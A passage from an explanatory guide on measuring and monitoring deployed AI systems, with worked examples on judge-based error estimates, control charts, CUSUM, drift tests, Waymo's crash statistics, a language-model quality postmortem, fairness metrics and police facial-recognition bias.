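Only the version with the best λ improves on ignoring the judge. It is about as precise as an estimate from 660 human labels, so using the judge saves the agency roughly 260 manual checks.

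The ranking can change if the agency reuses old human labels. Suppose the assistant's true error rate rises from 5% to 10% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now reports 13.5%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly returns 10%. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample and a λ of 0.46 gives about 7%, because it starts from an outdated human result. Lee and colleagues point out that, in general, the Rogan–Gladen formula remains unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's behaviour does not. An agency that can label a fresh random sample each month should use prediction-powered inference with the best λ. One that can get human labels only once or twice a year is better off with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but should recalibrate when the assistant or the judge changes, since the judge may find new kinds of mistakes harder to catch.

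### Estimates without labels

Sometimes an agency needs an error rate before it has any new labels. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies and articles, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that organisations often use changes in a model's inputs or predictions as a stand-in for its performance. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it cannot be converted into an error rate. For instance, a surge of applications from students might be harder or easier for the screening model to judge.

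If the model's confidence scores are well calibrated, adding up the scores of all unflagged applications gives the expected number of missed errors. If the 8,600 scores average 2.3%, the agency should expect about 200 missed errors.

Another method needs older cases with known answers. If the model got 8% of them wrong, the agency finds the confidence level that 8% of those older cases fell below. If 12% of this month's cases fall below that level, the agency estimates an error rate of 12%. This works only if the relationship between low confidence and mistakes hasn't changed.

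Both methods can still work after some changes in the mix of applications. If more people with complicated finances apply and the model's scores are accurate for them, the average score will rise along with the number of missed errors. But a model trained on few such applicants may give their applications scores of 2% when 6% contain an error.

No label-free estimate can detect every change. Suppose the government tightens a rule on savings, and 400 of the unflagged applications that used to be correct now contain an error. Applicants fill in the same forms, so the model receives the same inputs and produces the same scores as before. Any estimate based only on those inputs and scores will also stay the same, but missed errors have risen from 200 to 600. If correct flags stay at 800, recall has fallen from 80% to 57%. Only new labels could reveal this. Label-free estimates are therefore most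 useful for deciding when to bring forward an audit, and a steady estimate is not a good reason to cancel one.

### Testing the product people use

Even with perfect labels, a test can measure the wrong system. Developers offer language models through chat websites and apps, and through an API, which lets software send requests directly. Testing through the API is cheaper, but the chat product may add hidden instructions, filters and other features, so its error rate may differ.

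De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six chatbots through APIs. They caution that voters might see different responses in the consumer products, which can include election safeguards that the APIs lack. They had to enter the questions by hand into the sixth chatbot, Meta's, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. Meta had complained to CBS News about an earlier test of election answers, saying that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its public product directed users to official sources in most responses to the same questions.

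For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the chat interface. Neither adding published versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests nor changing the API's settings closed the accuracy gap.

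The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same model, so some of the gap may come from different versions. They also switched off personalisation and, where possible, web search, which many users have on. Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score therefore would not reliably give the product's score. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, several differences between the two routes even reversed when the underlying GPT model changed. Developers also make many updates without announcing them, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), so a comparison can go out of date without the testers knowing.

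Outside testers often have little choice, because a website's terms of service may forbid automated questions. But the benefit agency can log the answers its own assistant gives applicants, along with the date and model version, and draw its audit sample from that log.

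## Tracking error rates over time

Each audit gives the benefit agency one error rate, and the next audit will give a slightly different one even if the system has not changed. The agency needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to random sampling.

### Control charts

Suppose checkers examine a random 500 of the month's 10,000 applications and find out whether the screening model got each one right. The baseline error rate is 8%, so they should find about 40 mistakes, but 34 in one month and 47 in the next would be unremarkable. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, plots each month's rate between two limits. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

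limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 500, the limits are about 4.4% and 11.6%. If the true rate stays at 8%, the monthly rate falls outside these limits about once in 400 months. A rate below the lower limit is also worth investigating, since the checkers may have become less thorough.

Limits of three standard errors give few false alarms, but they are slow to detect a real change. Suppose the true error rate rises to 10%, which means 200 more wrong decisions a month. Checkers would find about 50 mistakes in a typical month, well inside the limits. The measured rate would go above 11.6% in only about one month in nine or ten, so the agency could easily wait most of a year for an alarm. Limits of two standard errors (5.6% and 10.4%) would cut the average wait to about three months, but they would also give a false alarm every two years or so. If the agency can afford it,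 checking more applications is better. With 2,000 checked a month, the three-standard-error limits are 6.2% and 9.8%, and after a rise to 10%, about six in every ten months would trigger an alarm.

One month of data is too little to set the baseline. If the agency by chance recorded 7% in the first month instead of the true 8%, the upper limit would drop to 10.4%, and false alarms would occur every three or four years instead of every few decades. A baseline from a full year of checks (6,000 applications) has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

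The overall error rate keeps the arithmetic simple here, but it can hide a drop in recall if false positives also drop. The agency should chart recall and the false positive rate separately, using the same method.

### Adding up small excesses

With a control chart, the agency judges each month separately, so five slightly bad months in a row raise no alarm. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds the excess errors together:

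new total = previous total + errors found − 45, or zero if that is negative

The 45 is halfway between the 40 mistakes expected at the baseline and the 50 expected at an error rate of 10%. While the rate is 8%, the total tends to fall back to zero. At 10%, it grows by about five a month. The agency raises an alarm when it reaches 18. In this invented run, the true rate rises to 10% at the start of month 3:

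| Month | Errors in 500 | Error rate | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 7.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 8.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 47 | 9.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 53 | 10.6% | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 9.2% | 11 |
| 6 | 55 | 11.0% | 21 (alarm) |

No month went above 11.6%, so the control chart would have stayed silent throughout. The averages for each method are:

| Method | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 10% |
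|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three standard errors | About 400 months | 9 to 10 months |
| Control chart, two standard errors | About 25 months | 3 months |
| CUSUM with an alarm at 18 | About 400 months | 4 months |

With the CUSUM, the agency makes about 1,000 fewer wrong decisions than with the three-standard-error chart, using the same labels and with about the same number of false alarms. This version detects only increases, and the agency has tuned it for a rise to 10%. If the error rate suddenly doubled to 16%, either method would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first month. The delays assume that labels arrive immediately. If an investigation takes three months, each delay is three months longer.

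### Tests that allow repeated looks

If an analyst tests every month whether the error rate differs from 8%, using an ordinary significance test at the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Pooling all the data so far and retesting as more arrives also raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 19% by the tenth test. The chance keeps growing with every test because the 5% guarantee covers only a single test at a sample size fixed in advance.

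Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm however often the analyst checks the results. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the error rate is above 8%. Each mistake that checkers find multiplies the gambler's money by 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.978. If the true error rate is 8%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check the gambler's money after every application and raise an alarm if it reaches €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

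If the true rate is 10% from the start, the gambler needs about 1,200 applications on average, or two and a half months, to reach €20. But if the rate stays at 8% for a year first, the gambler will typically have less than a millionth of a euro left, and will need more than another year at 10% to reach €20. The CUSUM avoids this because its total never falls below zero, although it will eventually give a false alarm. An anytime-valid test is therefore good for checking whether last week's update made the model worse, and a CUSUM is better for indefinite monitoring.

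### Two kinds of drift

An error rate can rise from 8% to 10% for different reasons. Input drift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in the cases the system receives. Concept drift is a change in how those cases relate to the correct answers. Suppose the model gets 6% of simple applications wrong and 16% of complicated ones:

| | Before | After input drift | After concept drift |
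|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications that are complicated | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate on simple applications | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Error rate on complicated applications | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 10% | 10% |

After input drift, the model is as accurate as before on each type of application but receives more of the hard ones. Concept drift makes it less accurate on both types, as would happen with the tightened savings rule described earlier.

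Many organisations test for input drift because it doesn't require labels. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes a variable such as age, compares the share of applicants at or below each value in two periods, and finds the largest gap. The test would probably detect the input drift in the table if the agency ran it on a variable that reflects how complicated an application is. It would not detect the concept drift, because the applications look the same as before.

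These tests also raise alarms over harmless changes. With 10,000 applications in each period, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. If 32% of applicants are under 30 this month and 30% were a year ago, the test raises an alarm even if the model is equally accurate at every age. With 500 applications in each period, the gap would have to be 8.6 points, so the test's sensitivity depends on the number of applications, not on harm to applicants. Testing 40 variables at the 5% level produces two false alarms a month on average. Seasonal changes add more unless the agency compares each month with the same month a year earlier.

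A better procedure keeps the question of whether the data has changed apart from the question of whether performance has suffered. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating both as two-sample hypothesis tests, which compare data from before deployment with data from after it. The first stage looks for a shift in the data. If there is one, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that the organisation set in advance:

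- null hypothesis: baseline performance − current performance ≤ margin
- alternative: baseline performance − current performance > margin

The margin prevents alarms over differences that are real but too small to matter. Suppose the agency's baseline is 8% from 6,000 applications, its margin is one percentage point, and 1,500 checks in one quarter give an error rate of 10%. An ordinary test gives strong evidence that the rate has risen (a one-sided p-value of about 0.01). The evidence that it has risen by more than one percentage point is weak (a p-value of about 0.12), so the agency would keep watching. If the error rate were 10.5%, the second p-value would fall to 0.04 and the agency would act.

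An agency should run the performance test on a schedule, whatever the input tests find. If it uses only label-free tests in the first stage and runs the performance test only after they detect a shift, it could miss a serious fall in performance, because detecting concept drift requires labels. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved between types of patient, because a stable average can hide a decline for one subgroup.

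This position paper covers predictive models in medicine but not language models. It lists the shortage of labels and the difficulty of detecting gradual declines as open problems. It mentions CUSUM charts and anytime-valid methods only in passing, although a hospital that repeated an ordinary two-sample test every month would have the false-alarm problem described above.

### What practitioners do

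Concept drift gets little attention in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in real use. Of these, 37 were academic publications and 57 were "gray literature", mostly tool vendors' websites and preprints. Drift in input features was among the most commonly monitored properties, while only two sources covered concept drift. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and anyone who measures performance with fresh labels will see the effects of concept drift even if they don't call it that.

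There is little evidence that the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. A buyer could ask a vendor for the tool's time between false alarms and its detection delay (both in the table of methods above), or test the tool by replaying a known fault.

Problems also seem easier to find than to explain. In the same review, 31 sources reported difficulty tracing a fault to one part of a system, the most common challenge. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30 sources, and 15 mentioned alert quality and thresholds. Vendors wrote many of the sources and have reason to stress the problems their products address.

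For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, using 25 questions. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid survey platform. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitored their live systems. Automated techniques were the most common, at 47%, followed by manual monitoring at 19% and user feedback at 9%. Some complained of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because so many alarms are false.

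Most respondents said they found and fixed problems within two days (16% in less than a day and 44% in one to two days), while about 40% needed three days or more. A team with 500 labels a month could not detect a two-point rise in the error rate within two days, so the faster times probably describe crashes, slow responses and other obvious failures. The figures also exclude declines that respondents never noticed. The sample was small and more than a third of respondents lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

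### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes their crash rates. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same places is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

The size of the reduction depends partly on how the company built the benchmark:

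- **Unit.** In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it compares them with crashed vehicles. A comparison with the number of crashes would make its record look worse than it is.
- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.
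- **Location.** The benchmark covers the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and the reductions are 90% and 71%. If Waymo shifted its miles from San Francisco to Phoenix, the overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove exactly as well in each city.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which Waymo features among its research partners, did its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Researchers judged which crashes met that standard and found 64. For these crashes, the reduction was only 35%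 in San Francisco, against 76% in Phoenix, whereas Waymo's injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The two analyses use different outcomes, periods and benchmarks, so the difference does not show that either is wrong, but it does suggest that the results for individual cities are less reliable than the overall result.

For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who are more sceptical. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly answers this objection. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and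 Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo's cars reliably with the US average. When Zipper wrote, the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is a higher rate than the US average of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. There is also another mismatch of units, because the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes and the US figure counts deaths.

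The most important criticism for tracking is that Waymo pools every software version since its driverless service began. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. A cumulative rate responds slowly to recent changes. Waymo's figures show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles through December 2025, and the same rate over 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. If the rate had doubled to 1.42 that quarter, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%.

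A quarterly control chart would clearly show such a doubling. At 0.71 per million miles, Waymo should expect 36 injury crashes in a quarter with that mileage. For counts of rare events, the standard error is about the square root of the expected count, which here is 6. Control limits three standard errors either side of 36 are 18 and 54, and a doubling would give about 72 crashes. The actual count of 27 is inside the limits, so it is not good evidence that the cars had improved. A 25% increase, to 45 crashes, would also usually go unnoticed.

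Waymo says that splitting the miles into shorter periods reduces statistical power, and that it evaluates each software release before using it on the road. Both points are reasonable, but the company could publish quarterly figures alongside the cumulative ones. Some faults would still not appear in any crash rate. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is dangerous even when nobody is hurt.

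Outsiders can do these calculations only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Quality loss in a live language model

A language model's answers can get worse without any change to the model. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure faults that had degraded some Claude models' answers in August and early September. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the problem worse, and at its peak two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The other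 two faults began in late August, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Users complained before Anthropic understood what was wrong. The company said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. The three faults also overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back other changes, and said it would run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems.

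The benefit agency could miss a similar fault in its assistant, which has an error rate of 5%. Suppose 0.8% of questions go to a faulty server and every answer from it is wrong. The overall rate would rise to about 5.8%, still below the 7.9% upper limit of a control chart based on 500 answers a month. Only about four of those 500 answers would come from the faulty server. If the agency sampled 50 answers from each server instead, it would find the fault immediately. It could also sample separately by model version, language and any other grouping where a fault could affect only some users.

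### Responding to an alarm

The agency should first confirm that the error rate has really risen. A blind recheck of some of the labels from the month that triggered the alarm would show whether a new checker or a new form has changed what counts as an error. The agency should also draw a fresh sample, because that month probably overstates the rise. With 1,000 new checks and a true error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, just enough to tell 10% from 8%. If the errors could do serious harm, caseworkers should take over the affected decisions during these checks.

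To find the cause, the agency can compare the date the rise began with a dated log of changes to the model, forms, data feeds and rules. It can also break the errors down by type of application, as in the drift table. Among 20 types, one will probably look bad by chance, so the agency needs to check any suspicious type with a new sample of that type.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Rolling back to an earlier version works well after a faulty update if the agency has kept the old version and its settings. It does not correct drift, because the old model would receive the same changed applications.

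Retraining can help with drift if the agency has enough labels from after the change. If the savings rule changed last month, a model trained on the past year's cases will mostly learn the old rule. Some systems retrain automatically on new data, which lets them adapt quickly. Dolin and colleagues warn that these updates can fit random fluctuations and lower accuracy without anyone noticing, and that a constantly changing model is hard to audit. It is safer to retrain a separate copy and deploy it only if it passes the tests in the metric specifications.

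The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI agree such changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods and the results meet the agreed criteria. Other changes may need a new application.

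The benefit agency could write a similar plan. It might allow the technical team to retrain the model on newer cases with the same inputs, but require approval from the head of benefit payments before the team adds an input such as an applicant's address. Such a plan is useful only if someone measures the model's performance. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

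If no remedy works, or nobody can find the cause, the agency should withdraw the model, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Withdrawal is practical only if caseworkers can choose which applications to investigate each month without the model, so some of them need to keep doing that work while it is running.

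## Measuring differences between demographic groups

The benefit agency calculates its metrics separately for each group of applicants to find out whether errors affect one group more than others. To do this, it needs to know each applicant's group, which many agencies do not record. It also has to repeat the comparison after release, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

### The main fairness metrics

One month of data from the benefit example gives these results:

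| Metric | Share that should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flagged applications / all applications | 1,004 / 8,000 = 12.6% | 396 / 2,000 = 19.8% |
| Equal recall | Correct flags / applications with an error | 576 / 720 = 80% | 224 / 280 = 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | Wrong flags / applications without an error | 428 / 7,280 = 5.9% | 172 / 1,720 = 10.0% |
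| Equal precision | Correct flags / all flags | 576 / 1,004 = 57.4% | 224 / 396 = 56.6% |

The model has equal recall and almost equal precision for both groups, but it fails the other two tests. An applicant in Group B whose form is in order is 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as one in Group A.

The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls demographic parity "statistical parity". It also describes "equalized odds", which requires both recall and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. The benefit model does not meet this requirement because only its recall is equal across groups.

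Calibration is a check on the risk scores, not the flags. As a fairness metric, it has to hold in each group separately. If 200 applications from Group A and 80 from Group B score about 25%, about 50 applications from Group A and 20 from Group B should contain an error. The agency then repeats the check for other score ranges.

The impact ratio divides one group's rate of a favourable outcome by the rate of the group that does best. US federal guidelines on hiring, issued in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, and New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software also report impact ratios. In hiring, the favourable outcome is being selected. For a benefit applicant, it is not being flagged, so the ratio is 80.2% / 87.5% = 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold. If the agency instead compares the shares it flagged, the ratio is 12.6% / 19.8%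 = 0.63, which is below the threshold.

The two ratios differ because most people in both groups get the favourable outcome, and two shares close to 100% always have a ratio close to 1. A model that flagged 1% of Group A and 20% of Group B would flag Group B 20 times as often but still pass, with a ratio of 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81. When the unfavourable outcome is rare, the agency should publish the rates alongside any ratio.

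### Why the metrics disagree

The gap in false positive rates comes from the base rates, which are 9% in Group A and 14% in Group B. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, the model makes recall × p × N correct flags and FPR × (1 − p) × N wrong ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing wrong flags by correct flags must give (1 − precision) / precision. Solving for the false positive rate gives:

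FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

For Group A, this is 0.099 × 0.743 × 0.80, or 5.9%. For Group B, it is 0.163 × 0.768 × 0.80, or 10.0%. The second and third factors are nearly the same in both groups, but the first is 65% larger in Group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if base rates differ between groups and the model makes mistakes, equal precision rules out having both equal recall and equal false positive rates. The paper examined a dispute over COMPAS, software that scored US defendants on their risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants who did not. The developer replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants rated higher risk did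 reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct, and the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a model is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of errors in that group. Let x be the average score of applications with an error and y the average score of those without:

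p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

In this example, a model predicts each applicant's probability of having an error. Its predictions are calibrated within each group, and about 9% of applicants in Group A and 14% in Group B have errors. If the average prediction for applicants with errors is 50% in both groups, the average for applicants without errors has to be 4.9% in Group A and 8.1% in Group B. Applicants without errors therefore look riskier on average in Group B than in Group A. When the groups have different error rates, both averages can be equal across the groups only if the model is perfect, predicting 100% for every applicant with an error and zero for everyone else.

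The agency could close the gap in false positive rates by raising the cut-off for Group B until the model wrongly flags only 101 of its applicants. This would also remove some correct flags. If 190 remained, Group B's recall would fall to 68% and its precision would rise to 65%, so the groups would differ in recall and precision instead of false positive rate. The agency would also be treating two people with the same risk score differently because of their group, which may be unlawful.

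Improving the model is better where possible. If the agency could halve the wrong flags in both groups without losing correct ones, the false positive rates would fall to 2.9% and 5.0%. The ratio between them would not change, but the gap would shrink from 4.1 points to 2.1.

### Which metric to put first

The choice depends mainly on who is harmed by a mistake. For the benefit agency, there is a good case for putting equal false positive rates first, because a wrong flag puts someone who filled in the form correctly through an investigation. The false positive rate is also fairly easy to measure when investigators open every flagged file. If Group B really had 250 or 350 errors instead of 280, its false positive rate would be 9.8% or 10.4%, but its recall would be 90% or 64%.

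Equal recall matters more when being flagged helps a person. If a hospital's model finds 80% of cancers in men and 60% in women, a larger share of women with cancer go without treatment. The same would apply to the benefit agency if many of the errors were underpayments.

When precision is equal, a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. If precision were 57% in Group A and 35% in Group B, the model would probably be flagging Group B applications on weaker evidence. The agency could not be sure, because precision is an average over all flagged applications, so it also depends on how many score far above the cut-off.

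With calibrated scores, a single cut-off treats people with the same risk the same way, which suits an agency that chooses its cut-off by cost. But calibration alone guarantees little. If 9% of Group A and 14% of Group B had made an error, a model that gave everyone their group's rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated. Its scores would not separate people who had made an error from others in the same group, and a cut-off of 10% would flag everyone in Group B and nobody in Group A.

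Demographic parity requires no ground truth, so the agency can calculate it immediately, using every application. People who distrust the recorded outcomes have good reason to prefer it. But it ignores outcomes, so the agency could achieve parity by flagging another 580 people in Group A at random, which would help nobody in Group B.

The agency can report all of these metrics, but its specification should name in advance the one that has a failure threshold.

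### Base rates from biased records

Explaining a gap by different base rates assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. Suppose the agency's investigators search Group B's files more thoroughly, and find 95% of the errors in Group B but only 60% in Group A. If about 15% of applications in both groups contain an error, the recorded rates will be about 14% for Group B and 9% for Group A. The agency would then use a difference created by its own uneven searches to justify the gap in false positive rates. Recall and precision would also be wrong, because some of Group A's applications recorded as error-free contain errors.

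Random audits give better estimates of base rates, as long as the checkers examine every file equally thoroughly and do not know the applicant's group or risk score. Audits cannot show whether a real difference is fair. If the form is available in only one language and people in Group B make more honest mistakes as a result, an audit will correctly record a higher base rate for Group B. Translating the form would help more than adjusting the model.

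### How many cases a comparison needs

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, the agency needs about this many cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists). For false positive rates of 5.88% and 10%, n is about 670 truly negative cases in each group. To find that many, checkers would have to examine about 740 applications from Group A and 780 from Group B. A simple random sample of all applications would need about 2,800, because only a fifth come from Group B.

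The agency in the example needs fewer extra checks because its investigators already find every wrong flag. With one month of data, the estimated gap is 4.1 points, plus or minus 1.5. The full number of extra checks is necessary when testing a model before release, or in any system where nobody routinely follows up the flags.

Comparing combinations of groups requires far more cases. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, so the agency would need 6,700 truly negative cases, 670 for each. If the smallest combination made up 2% of applicants and 12% of its applications contained an error, a simple random sample would have to include about 38,000 applications, nearly four months' worth, to find 670 truly negative ones from that group.

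Ten groups also form 45 possible pairs. If the agency tests every pair at the 5% level, it should expect about two false alarms even if the model's true error rates are the same for every group. A standard correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the requirement to about 1,440 truly negative cases in each group. Testing only a few comparisons chosen in advance requires fewer cases.

Fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule ignore sample size. An employer that selected candidates by coin toss from 20 men and 20 women would fail the rule 46% of the time. With very large groups, a real and harmful difference can pass. Ferrara recommends replacing the fixed cut-off with a hypothesis test suited to the size of each group, and reporting the smallest gap that the test could have detected. If each group has 100 truly negative cases and one group's false positive rate is 5.9%, the other's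 must be about 19% for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of "no significant difference" in groups that small would be weak evidence of fairness.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

UK police search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects, using images from sources such as CCTV and phones. The software compares each image with about 19 million photos of people taken in custody and returns those with a similarity score above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every possible match.

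The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software, a Cognitec product, for the Home Office. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 custody photos, divided evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men. The collection included another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, where any match above the threshold was a false positive.

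| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

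At a threshold of 0.80, recall is about 99% for each ethnic group, but false positive rates differ widely. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but recall is 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black volunteers. The evidence that recall differs between white and Black volunteers is fairly weak (p = 0.033, with no correction for multiple tests). The evidence that white volunteers had fewer false positives at 0.80 is much stronger (p < 0.001).

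The sizes of these gaps are less certain than their existence. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the 95% interval for their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white people probably comes from a single false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so any claim that one group's rate is 100 times another's is very imprecise. The laboratory also counts a system as equitable if differences are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet in smaller tests.

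A false match harms the person in the database, not the person in the searched photo. The laboratory therefore estimated who would wrongly be the top match if searches followed the demographic pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches but account for 1% of arrests among the three ethnic groups. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches, compared with 69% of arrests.

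Real searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' photos were sharp, but CCTV images often are not, and a database of 19 million photos contains many more lookalikes than one of 180,000. The test also left out the human checks, which may catch some false matches.

#### The change of threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. NPCC documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

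That fall does not show how much useful information the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold kept 92% of the correct matches, but blurred images get lower scores, so the loss in real searches could be much larger. The police could have measured this loss by sampling searches that returned a match only at the lower threshold and checking how many had identified the right person.

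The NPCC's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the NPCC reverted to the old threshold to protect the public and had reissued training and guidance to users. The Home Office said the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances", and that the setting used by police found over 99% of true matches. Neither body would disclose the threshold. If the 99% comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

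The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, *Police*, 2026). But the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

#### What happened in 2026

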